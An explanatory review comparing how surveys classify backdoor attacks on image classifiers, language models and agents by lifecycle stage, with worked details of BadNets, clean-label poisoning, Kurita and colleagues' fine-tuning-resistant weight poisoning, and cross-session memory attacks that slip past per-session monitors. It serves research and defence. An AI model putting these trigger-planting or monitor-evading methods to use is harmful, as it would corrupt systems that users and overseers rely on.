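# How surveys classify backdoor attacks on large language models and agents by lifecycle stage

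## What a backdoor is, and how a language model is built and used

A backdoor is a rule planted in a machine-learning system that makes it behave as an attacker chose when a certain feature appears in its input, and normally otherwise. That feature, called the trigger, might be a sticker on a road sign, a rare word in a sentence, a topic or a file path. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. In an image classifier the payload is usually a wrong label. In a language model it may be a harmful answer, and in an agent (a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results) it may be an unwanted action. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

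Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with two related kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input altered to make an honestly trained model give a wrong answer, so the attacker exploits a weakness the model already had. In conventional data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data to make the model worse at everything, which its owner will notice. A backdoor attacker may also corrupt training data, but wants the model to keep doing its job well.

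Research on backdoors grew quickly from 2017, first on image classifiers and later on language models. Surveys commonly sort the attacks by the stage of building or using a model at which the attacker intervenes. To follow the surveys, a reader needs to know a few measures, the early attacks on image classifiers, and what the stages are.

### Measuring a backdoor

The poison rate is the share of a dataset or document store that the attacker supplied or altered. For the rest, let f be the trained model, x an input whose correct label is y, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the label the attacker wants. Then:

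Clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

Attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

The condition in the second line comes from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). It excludes inputs whose correct label is the attacker's label. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) omits this condition and defines the ASR over all test inputs that carry the trigger.

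Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 film reviews, 100 of which an attacker supplied. The poison rate is 1%. The company tests the classifier on 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and it labels 470 of each correctly, so clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker wants negative reviews to be labelled positive. When the attacker adds the trigger to the 500 negative reviews, the classifier labels 450 of them positive, so the ASR is 90%. It labelled 30 of the same reviews positive without the trigger, so the fair comparison is 90% against 6%. If the attacker also adds the trigger to the 500 positive reviews and the classifier labels 495 of them positive, the looser definition, which counts both groups, gives 945 out of 1,000, or 94.5%, for the same backdoor.

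Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same input can produce the payload on one attempt and not on the next. If the payload appears on 20% of independent attempts, a researcher who gives every input ten attempts and counts any success will report an ASR of about 89%. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per input.

### The first attacks on image classifiers

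In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who gives training data to an outside firm to train a model, then checks the model on held-out images. The dishonest firm copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, changes their labels and trains the model on both the originals and the altered copies. On handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in a corner as the trigger, the researchers tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while at least 99.9% of triggered images received the attacker's label. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

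They then tested the attack on American road signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored model misread 90% to 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker used. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor.

In the last experiment, a user downloads a backdoored model that classifies American traffic signs and retrains its final layers on clean Swedish ones. The backdoor was meant only to lower accuracy, by making the model give a randomly chosen wrong label when the trigger was present. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, where a model without the backdoor scored 70.2%. The same kind of backdoor, with a yellow square as the trigger, had lowered accuracy on triggered American signs to 1.3%, so retraining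 weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add a few examples. The experiments used a face-recognition system and a collection of some 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. When the trigger was one particular face, five poisoned photographs were enough to make the system mistake slightly altered versions of that face for the target person in all ten repetitions. When the trigger was a pair of glasses that anyone could wear, 57 poisoned photographs gave an ASR of around 90%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and a different pair of glasses did not activate the backdoor.

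A poison rate of about 0.01%, calculated from 57 examples in 600,000, would be misleading because the training procedure drew 90 photographs per person in each pass, however many were on file. The attacker's share of the photographs used in training therefore depended on how many photographs of the target the collection held. The attack's success also depended on the trigger. With large black-framed glasses faintly blended into the training photographs, the same number of examples gave an ASR of only 7.25%.

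Both papers used dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned examples have false labels. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit will look wrong to anyone who inspects it. Turner and colleagues showed that finding such examples takes little effort. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 images and ranked all 50,000 by how badly a small classifier trained on clean data predicted their labels. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the worst predictions.

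Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used it to make a classifier mislabel one specific test image. Their attack has no trigger the attacker could add to other inputs, so it is not a backdoor as defined here.

Making a clean-label backdoor is harder. The obvious method is to add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, but when Turner and colleagues tried this, even 25% poisoning raised the ASR above 50% for only one class. A model that can recognise a bird by its wings can label the image correctly without learning that a corner pattern means "bird". Turner and colleagues then distorted the poisoned images slightly, so that the real features became harder to use and the trigger became the easier cue.

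### Six attack surfaces

By 2020 there were enough attacks to need sorting, and Gao and colleagues divided them into six "attack surfaces". This older scheme is based on stages, and the later ones for language models can be compared with it.

| Surface | How the attacker gets in | ASR, as Gao and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | The attacker tampers with a software library that others use for training, and needs no access to their data or models. | High |
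| Outsourcing | The contractor who trains the model plants the backdoor, with full control of data and training. | Very high |
| Pretrained | The attacker publishes a backdoored model, which victims then adapt to tasks of their own. | Medium |
| Data collection | The attacker puts poisoned examples where the victim gathers data, and has no control over training. | Medium |
| Collaborative learning | Many participants train a shared model on their private data, and one of them sends in poisoned updates. | High |
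| Post-deployment | The attacker alters the weights of a model already in use, for example by flipping bits in memory. | Medium |

The scheme classifies attacks by both the affected stage and the attacker's capabilities, and these criteria sometimes conflict. *BadNets* reasonably appears under both outsourcing and pretrained models, since it contains an attack of each kind. Placing the attack by Chen and colleagues under outsourcing is harder to defend. Gao and colleagues describe the attacker in that work as having access to the training data and the model, but Chen and colleagues expressly ruled this out. By the review's own definitions, the attack belongs under data collection.

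On all six surfaces the attacker's change ends up in the model itself. With language models, the attacker can also put the change outside the model.

### How a language model is built, and who supplies the data

Construction starts with pretraining. The model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training reduces as

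Loss = −Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

which is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. The text comes mostly from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists a main mix from crawled sources, a later mix of higher-quality data and a large collection of scientific PDFs. Anyone whose page a crawler visits can therefore contribute. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Gao and colleagues note that the bar was a web page with which at least three Reddit users had interacted.

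A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. These datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus and come from mixed sources. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, and about 7,000 from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Others are mathematics problems written by language models. Training examples can therefore come from chatbot users, volunteers, the operators of other models and whoever assembles the dataset.

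Preference training then teaches the model which of several acceptable-looking answers people like better. In the original method, which *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) describes for OpenAI's InstructGPT, human workers rank the model's answers, and a second model, usually called the reward model, learns from the rankings to score new ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. The people who rank the answers are a small group with a lot of influence. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), thanks fewer than forty labelers by name.

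Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without using a reward model. It changes the weights directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Developers often reuse such pairs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a set of 378,301 pairs that Ai2 built from its own model's answers. The study used this set unchanged for every other model it trained. A poisoned pair in a popular set would likewise reach every model trained on that set.

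Models differ in which of these steps they go through and in what order. Of the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 goes through instruction tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning that rewards outputs a program can verify, such as correct mathematical answers. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of OLMo 3 skips instruction tuning. So "the stage after instruction tuning" can mean different things for different models.

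Many developers then release the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Other people download them, fine-tune them on their own data and often upload the result. At this stage, an outsider can supply a whole model. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) identifies the two routes that attackers commonly exploit, which are uploading poisoned datasets and uploading backdoored models for others to use.

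When a language model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and new information reaches it through the prompt, the text it reads before it answers. A prompt can include a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the new question, sometimes with an instruction at the start. The model picks up the pattern from these examples without further training. The prompt's writer, who supplies the examples, may be the user, the developer of an application, or a third party whose template the developer copied.

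Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents from a store to the prompt. A search component, the retriever, typically turns the question and every document in the store into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Anyone who can write to the store can supply these documents, which may mean a few employees for a company handbook or almost anybody for a wiki or the open web. The retriever is itself a trained model, with its own training data and weights.

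An agent repeats the cycle. The model reads its task, writes a reasoning step and requests an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, which the model reads to decide what to do next. Some agents also save notes to a memory for later tasks. The model therefore also reads text from tool makers, from whoever wrote the pages and files the agent opens and, if the agent has a memory, from earlier sessions.

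### Insertion, storage and activation

Zhou and colleagues split a backdoor attack into two steps, injection and activation. It helps to distinguish the insertion stage, when the attacker's change enters; the storage location, where the backdoor stays until activation; and the activation stage, when the system reads the trigger and produces the payload.

The "latent backdoor" of Yao and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe in detail, separates all three. The attacker takes a face-recognition model and picks a target person the model does not yet know. The attacker retrains the model on public photographs of that person until the trigger produces much the same pattern of activity in one of the inner layers as the person's face does. The attacker then deletes the person from the list of possible outputs and publishes the model. A defender who checks every output label for a backdoor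 finds nothing, because the target's label does not exist yet. Later, a company downloads the model, adds the target person to its list of employees and retrains the last layers, which unknowingly completes the backdoor. The model then identifies a stranger who shows the trigger to the camera as that employee.

The insertion stage here is the preparation of the pretrained model, the storage location is the weights of an inner layer, and the activation stage is the company's deployed system. Each gives a defender a different chance to stop the attack. In this case the storage location is the weak point, because the ASR falls to almost zero if the company also retrains the layers before the one that holds the association.

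In a language model, the points at which a backdoor is inserted, stored and activated can be further apart. For example, an attacker might falsify a few rankings in a preference dataset. The backdoor would then remain in the weights through release and further fine-tuning, and the trigger might arrive months later in a tool's reply to an agent. With a poisoned demonstration, all three happen in the prompt. Classifying both attacks by stage therefore requires choosing whether to go by insertion, storage or activation.

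## How surveys divide backdoor attacks on language models

Most survey authors don't explicitly state how they chose to divide backdoor attacks on language models. Some group attacks by when the attacker acts. Others group them by how much of the model the attacker retrains, which technique the attack uses, what the poisoned data look like, or which part of an agent the attacker targets.

An attacker can introduce a backdoor into a language model or agent through pretraining text, instruction data, preference data, the prompt, the retrieval store, the agent's memory or its tools. Classification schemes are easier to compare against this fixed list, because each scheme can give every entry point its own category, merge several, or leave some out.

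### The starting point in 2023

In 2023 most backdoor research on language still concerned models that label text rather than write it. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, divided the attacks into three "attack surfaces", according to the affected stage of the pipeline:

- **A pretrained model that the victim will fine-tune.** The backdoor has to survive training on the victim's own data.
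- **A pretrained model that the victim will prompt-tune.** Prompt-tuning adapts a model by searching for a good prompt to put around each input. The prompt may consist of ordinary words, or of learned lists of numbers that correspond to no words at all.
- **A final model.** The victim uses the attacker's model as it is, or pays the attacker to train one.

They divide attacks by stage because the stage largely determines what the attacker knows and wants. An attacker who trains the final model usually has access to the training data and every setting, and wants a high attack success rate, unchanged clean accuracy and triggers that read naturally. If the attacker instead publishes a pretrained model, they may know only its architecture, and they want a backdoor that works on whatever task the victim chooses. This is harder to achieve, and Cheng and colleagues observe that the success rate is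 usually lower for attacks on pretrained models than for attacks on the final model, because the attacker controls neither the victim's task nor their training method.

The first two surfaces have the same insertion stage and storage location. They differ only in what the victim does next, so the scheme classifies the victim's behaviour as much as the attacker's. The scheme suited the field at the time. Cheng and colleagues found that most work dealt with classification and only a few studies with text generation, perhaps because a model learns to connect a trigger with a single label more easily than with a complex piece of writing. The scheme fitted newer attacks less well. An attack on the reward model used in preference training was classified under prompt-tuning, and there is no category for retrieval stores, agent memory or tools.

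### Dividing by phase

Zhou and colleagues also divide attacks by stage, but they use the stage names that developers of large models use: pretraining, fine-tuning and inference, which is the model's use after training. They start from a general taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and the stage. They argue that most backdoor attacks on language models have the same goal, which is to corrupt the model's output, and require the same "white-box" access, meaning access to the training data or the inside of the model. They therefore use the stage to distinguish one attack from another.

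Zhou and colleagues describe a pretraining attacker as one who tampers with the data or the model itself. A fine-tuning attacker trains a publicly available model on poisoned data for some task, and they call this the most commonly exploited phase. At inference, the attacker cannot access the weights or the training data and so manipulates the input. The inference phase does not fit the starting assumption well, because several of the inference attacks in their tables need only "black-box" access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs.

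"Pretraining" also has a wider meaning here than elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues include attacks that edit the weights of a finished model, attacks in which a small backdoored model passes its backdoor to a larger one that learns from it, and some attacks that fine-tune a pretrained model on poisoned data. The category roughly means "before the victim receives the model", so counting its entries would not show how many attacks begin with a poisoned web page.

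*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) uses two main categories instead of three: training-time attacks, which require access to the training process or to the people and systems that assemble the data, and inference-time attacks, which need no training and work on a clean model. The training-time section has separate headings for supervised fine-tuning and for alignment, which here means preference training. The inference-time section has headings for retrieval, demonstrations in the prompt, and model editing, in which an attacker with access to the weights changes a small fraction of them directly.

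The rationale is that newer training methods, such as instruction tuning and preference training, depend on crowdsourced instructions and human feedback, which the developer does not fully control. The subheadings therefore separate instruction data from preference data, which the three phases of Zhou and colleagues do not. Pretraining has no heading, although it draws on more outside contributors than any other stage. Agents appear under supervised fine-tuning because the agent attacks that Liu and colleagues discuss there work by fine-tuning the model inside the agent.

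In model editing, the attacker changes stored weights before any user asks a question, but the scheme counts it as an inference-time attack only because it needs no training. The scheme therefore divides attacks by whether they need training, not by whether they happen before or after release. The survey's definition of a backdoor attack also does not quite fit the scheme, because it requires the attacker to contaminate the training data, which would rule out every inference-time attack.

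*Backdoor threats in large language models* (2025), a survey from Xi'an Jiaotong University, also focuses on the model's life cycle. It adds a comparison with backdoors in traditional deep learning to make the newer threats easier to grasp.

#### Retrieval, deployment and agents as phases

General surveys of language-model security cover backdoors alongside other attacks, and some use more phases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, divide the life cycle into five "scenarios": pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval-augmented generation, deployment and agents. They consider a division into training and inference too coarse, because each scenario involves its own kinds of data and processes, and so its own risks. They also wanted to cover scenarios that earlier surveys had neglected. All eleven surveys they compared covered deployment,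 but only two covered pretraining, one covered retrieval and none covered agents.

Wang and colleagues list who might be malicious in each scenario. In fine-tuning, the attacker may be a contributor who can alter part of the data, or a hired trainer who controls the whole process. In retrieval, a contributor can poison the document store without changing the model. In the agent scenario, the attacker plants the backdoor before the agent is deployed, and Wang and colleagues refer back to fine-tuning to explain how. Their scheme therefore uses "fine-tuning" for the stage where a backdoor is inserted and "agent" for the stage where it is activated, so one attack can belong to both. The deployment scenario covers users who write hostile prompts, for example to get around a model's safety training or steal its instructions, and has no separate backdoor category.

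Wang and colleagues include contributors to the training text among the possible attackers at pretraining, but connect them only with toxic and private material. In their scheme, the person who plants a backdoor is always the developer who trains and publishes the model. The scheme leaves out outsiders who plant backdoors by writing web pages, although they need far less access than a developer.

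Wang and colleagues also separate risks that only large language models face from risks common to all language models. They put poisoned instruction data and poisoned preference data in the first group, and backdoored pretrained models and poisoned supervised training in the second.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) divides attacks into three phases: training, inference and service deployment. It puts every backdoor under training because it defines a backdoor as a special kind of data poisoning in which the attacker embeds a trigger during training. It then divides backdoors into input-based, weight-based, reasoning-based and agent-based attacks. Yet the input-based group includes two attacks that involve no training, one that only adds documents to a retrieval store and another that only writes instructions into a prompt. Since the survey assigns all backdoors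 to the same phase, only the four subgroups distinguish between them.

#### Phases within fine-tuning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, apply the same approach to a single part of the pipeline. They divide attacks and defences by when someone intervenes:

- **Pre-tuning:** the attacker tampers with a model before the victim starts to fine-tune it.
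- **During tuning:** the attacker poisons instruction data or the training of a tool-using agent, or uploads harmful examples to a company's paid fine-tuning service.
- **Post-tuning:** the attacker publishes a harmful adapter, a small add-on file of weights that users attach to a model, or tampers with the layer that turns words into numbers.

The phases are meant to match each point of attack with a moment when a defender could act. Li and colleagues count preference training as fine-tuning, so instruction data and preference data share the middle phase. They leave out attacks that work only through prompts, examples or retrieved text, because these do not change the model's weights. They also leave out poisoned pretraining data, because they consider the resources and defences involved too different.

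Their survey also distinguishes backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift. After fine-tuning, a model may refuse harmful requests less often, or harmless ones more often, whether or not a trigger is present. One attack can cause both effects.

Li and colleagues also tested attacks and defences from different phases against each other. Defences built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another, which supports dividing attacks by timing. But the same defence also did better or worse depending on the model's architecture and earlier safety training. Attacks that edit weights had succeeded on older models but were much less effective on recent open ones. A survey that collects success rates from papers of different years won't show such changes, whichever categories it uses.

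### Dividing by how much of the model the attacker retrains

Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by how much computing power they need, into full-parameter fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning and no fine-tuning. Retraining a very large model takes computing power that many attackers don't have, and the difficulty grows with the number of parameters. Zhao and colleagues see a recent trend towards the last two categories.

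Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common parameter-efficient method, shows how much an attacker can save. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, full fine-tuning adjusts 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. In the last category, no fine-tuning, the attacker changes no weights and relies on the model's ability to follow the instructions and examples in a prompt.

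This scheme works well when the attacker does the training, but less well when the attacker only supplies data. Someone who uploads a poisoned instruction dataset does not decide how other people will train on it. If one developer retrains the whole model and another uses LoRA, the same dataset falls into two categories, depending on each developer's budget.

Zhao and colleagues divide attacks by fine-tuning method, which obscures several pipeline stages. Attacks through instruction data and preference data can both fall under full fine-tuning, and pretraining has no category. Poisoned demonstrations fit clearly under no fine-tuning, but the survey lists retrieval and agent attacks under fine-tuning. ELBA-Bench, a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks, uses a similar division. According to Li and colleagues, its two classes are parameter-efficient fine-tuning and no fine-tuning.

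### Dividing by technique

*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that lets researchers compare results on a common set of attacks, models and datasets, sorts attacks by mechanism. Its four groups are data poisoning, weight poisoning, hidden-state steering and chain-of-thought attacks, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the report of an American research programme on backdoors.

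In weight poisoning, the attacker changes the model's weights directly instead of altering training examples. Hidden-state steering pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it generates an answer, without changing the weights. A chain-of-thought attack targets the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer, for instance by adding a false step to the worked examples in the prompt.

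Grouping attacks by mechanism suits a benchmark, which runs and assesses many attacks with one standard procedure, because attacks with the same mechanism can share much of their software. The groups are less useful for questions about the pipeline. The TrojAI report lists pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt) as places where backdoors can enter a language model. *BackdoorLLM* puts the first three under data poisoning, even though a web author, a chatbot user and a paid annotator would each need a different kind of access. None of *BackdoorLLM*'s four groups is specific to retrieval stores, agent memory or tools.

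In *Rethinking Reasoning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) focus on attacks that exploit a model's reasoning. They argue that better reasoning gives attackers new ways to attack a model, and that earlier surveys had covered backdoors and the security of reasoning separately. They divide attacks into associative, passive and active. These categories can divide reasoning attacks more finely, but they are not pipeline stages, so they cannot show where in the pipeline an attack enters.

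### Dividing by the properties of the poison

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) focused mainly on terminology. They found that researchers had borrowed terms from work on image classifiers and used them inconsistently, so two papers could both report a stealthy poisoning attack and have little in common. "Stealthy" could mean that poisoned examples are hard to detect or that the attacker needs only a few of them. "Poisoning" could mean supplying bad data to someone else, or controlling the training and handing over a finished model.

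Their remedy is to describe each attack by four choices the attacker makes:

- **The poison set:** which examples the attacker alters.
- **The trigger function:** how the attacker alters them.
- **The poison behaviour:** what the model should do as a result.
- **The deployment:** whether the attacker supplies only data or also controls the training, and whether using the backdoor requires a change to the input.

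The poison set, trigger and behaviour can each be "concrete" or "meta". A concrete choice is a fixed operation on text, such as selecting every example that contains a certain name, while a meta choice depends on meaning, such as selecting every example about politics. An attacker might take all the political questions in a dataset, add one rare word to each and rewrite the answers to include an insult. The poison set and behaviour are then meta, and the trigger is concrete. If the attacker uploads the dataset for others to use, the deployment is data poisoning.

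Fendley and colleagues pair these choices with six metrics: attack success rate, performance on clean inputs, efficiency, persistence through later training, whether the labels are correct, and how well the poisoned data or model escapes detection. They discuss the literature under four themes: poisons based on concepts, stealthy poisons, persistent poisons, and poisons for unusual tasks.

This is the most detailed description of a poisoned dataset among the surveys, and it shows that researchers have neglected attacks that delete text. Nearly all the attacks insert or replace it. The review defines poisoning as an attack on training or fine-tuning, which excludes attacks on prompts, retrieval stores and agent memory. It has no separate categories for pretraining, instruction data and preference data. It also covers more than backdoors, because it includes attacks that make the model misbehave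 without a trigger.

### Dividing an agent into layers

An agent has more parts than a model, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses those parts as categories. Chu objects to taxonomies based on the type of attack because they do not show a designer where to put a defence. Two attacks may both count as "adversarial inputs" even though one requires a change to the model and the other requires better control of the agent's memory.

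The scheme has seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning and planning ("cognitive"), memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of installed packages and models, and governance, which covers logging and accountability. Two things belong in separate layers if the system trusts each independently and a defence for one cannot work for the other. Retrieval belongs to the memory layer. All the training stages share the foundation layer, so poisoned web text and a falsified human ranking would both be classified there.

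The second axis is time. It measures the gap between the moment an attacker plants something and the moment it does harm, which is different from how long the attack lasts. Chu has four classes:

- **Instantaneous:** the harm follows within the same call to the model.
- **Session-persistent:** it comes later in the same session.
- **Cross-session:** the agent saves the planted content to memory and acts on it in a later session.
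- **Not bounded by sessions:** the backdoor lies dormant in the weights or in an installed component until its trigger appears, or the agent's behaviour drifts gradually without any single planted cause.

This axis records how far apart insertion and activation are, which the other schemes leave out. In a cross-session attack, for example, one session contains a write to memory that looks ordinary, and another contains an ordinary read. A monitor that checks each session separately never examines the two together.

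Storage location often determines the time class, although Chu calls the two axes independent. Under the coding rules, an attack counts as dormant, the fourth class, only if the planted content is in the weights or the training data. A backdoor in the weights counts as dormant even if it fires on the first day, while a memory entry that waits a year for its trigger is still cross-session.

The argument for strict layers also has a weak point, because real attacks are seldom confined to one layer. Chu acknowledges this and describes several that cross layers. For instance, a poisoned memory entry takes effect when the agent copies it into the prompt, where a filter that reads prompts may catch it. Chu offers a proof that a defence which reads only one layer has no power against an attack confined to another, but this follows almost directly from assuming that the attack leaves no trace in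 the layer being read.

Chu placed 116 papers on the grid of seven layers and four time classes, some in more than one cell. The cells that combine the three highest layers with the two slowest time classes make up 6 of the 28 (21%), but received only 9 of the 144 placements (6.3%). One person did all the coding, so the exact counts are uncertain. The shortage is probably real, because Chu relaxed the citation requirement for recent papers on thinly covered areas, which should have helped fill the gaps.

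### The schemes side by side

The table leaves out *Backdoor threats in large language models*, whose life-cycle approach resembles the other divisions by phase.

| Scheme | Divides by | Categories | Stages merged or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Stage, and what the victim does next | Pretrained model for fine-tuning; pretrained model for prompt-tuning; final model | Puts preference data under prompt-tuning; no category for retrieval, memory or tools |
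| Zhou and colleagues | Phase | Pretraining; fine-tuning; inference | Merges instruction with preference data, and all inputs at the time of use |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the attack needs training | Training-time (supervised fine-tuning, alignment); inference-time (retrieval, demonstrations, model editing) | No heading for pretraining; agents come under fine-tuning |
| Wang and colleagues | Scenario in the life cycle | Pretraining; fine-tuning; retrieval; deployment; agents | Merges memory and tools under agents; no backdoors through outsiders' pretraining text |
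| Xu and Parhi | Phase, then target | Training (input-, weight-, reasoning- and agent-based); other phases hold no backdoors | Merges every stage under training |
| Li and colleagues | Timing relative to fine-tuning | Pre-tuning; during tuning; post-tuning | Merges instruction with preference data; leaves out pretraining text, prompts and retrieval |
| Zhao and colleagues | Amount of retraining | Full-parameter; parameter-efficient; none | Merges instruction with preference data; no category for pretraining |
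| *BackdoorLLM* | Technique | Data poisoning; weight poisoning; hidden-state steering; chain-of-thought | Merges all training data; no group for retrieval, memory or tools |
| Hu and colleagues | Type of attack on reasoning | Associative; passive; active | Has no stages |
| Fendley and colleagues | Properties of the poison | Poison set; trigger function; poison behaviour; deployment | Merges all training stages; leaves out prompts, retrieval and memory |
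| Chu | Part of the agent, and delay before harm | Seven layers; four time classes | Merges all training stages, and retrieval with memory |

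## Text triggers: the categories taken over from image classifiers

Many surveys also classify attacks by type of trigger. Zhou and colleagues, for example, distinguish triggers at the level of characters, words, sentences, syntax, meaning and style. Most of these categories date from 2019 to 2021, when researchers adapted backdoor attacks on image classifiers to text classifiers.

### A backdoor that survives the user's own training

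*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) considers a user who downloads a pretrained text model and fine-tunes it for a task such as spam detection. The attacker publishes the model but does not control the fine-tuning or know its settings. The attacker therefore inserts the backdoor while preparing the model for release, the backdoor is stored in the model's weights, and it activates in the user's finished classifier.

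The attacker's problem is that fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. Let θ be the published weights and FT(θ) the weights after the user's fine-tuning. Let L_P be a loss that is small when the model gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. The attacker wants the θ that minimises

L_P(FT(θ))

This is hard to minimise directly, because FT(θ) is itself the result of a training run. A simple shortcut is to minimise L_P(θ) and ignore the fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues instead worked out what one step of fine-tuning does to the backdoor. If L_FT is the user's loss and η the step size, one step changes L_P by approximately

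−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

Each gradient ∇ points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), their product is −1, so L_P rises by about η and the backdoor weakens. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for such conflicts and minimises

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An attacker who lacks the user's data can estimate L_FT from a public dataset for a similar task.

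The triggers were five short, meaningless strings, such as "cf" and "bb", that seldom occur in books. A common word would set off the backdoor by accident, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite it. Fine-tuning hardly changes a word's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, if the word is missing from the user's data. Before training, Kurita and colleagues replaced the triggers' embeddings with the average embedding of ten words typical of the attacker's label, such as words of praise for positive film reviews.

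They tested the attack on BERT, Google's widely used text model. The table compares the simple shortcut with the full method, which uses both the penalty and the replaced embeddings. A classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, so each input needs only one attempt.

| Task and attacker's label | Data the attacker had | ASR, shortcut | ASR, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, "positive" | The user's dataset | 100% | 100% |
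| Film reviews, "positive" | Other film reviews | 14.5% | 100% |
| Offensive posts, "not offensive" | The user's dataset | 99.2% | 100% |
| Offensive posts, "not offensive" | Other online comments | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| Spam, "not spam" | The user's dataset | 97.1% | 57.8% |
| Spam, "not spam" | Other emails | 97.3% | 60.5% |

On film reviews, the full method lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On spam, the shortcut ruined the classifier, whose score on clean emails fell from 99.0 to 41.0 out of 100, and this is the only reason the shortcut looks better there. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam was harder to attack because the emails contain so many obvious signs of spam.

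The results also depended on how the user trained the model. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the full method's ASR on film reviews fell from 100% to 63.1%, even though the attacker had the user's dataset. These settings also lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor from 92.9% to 90.9%.

Single-word triggers can also be found by testing every word in the vocabulary. Kurita and colleagues compared each word's effect as a trigger with its frequency, and the planted words stood out clearly for film reviews and offensive posts. But a trigger need not look odd to a reader. When the researchers used the names of five technology companies instead, the ASR on film reviews was still 100%.

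### A misplaced credit

Zhou and colleagues mistakenly write that *BadNets* used rare tokens such as "tq" and "cf" as triggers. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues attacked image classifiers, and the strings come from the work of Kurita and colleagues. The confusion probably arose because Kurita and colleagues named their shortcut "BadNet" after the image attack, and later researchers kept the name. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives the history correctly, but *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) also wrongly credits Gu and colleagues with inserting rare tokens.

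The mistake matters for classification because "BadNets" in a table of language-model results usually means only that the attacker inserted a fixed word, and doesn't identify the stage at which this happened. Kurita and colleagues put the word into a model before release, while *BackdoorLLM* uses the same name for a made-up word in instruction data.

### From pixels to words

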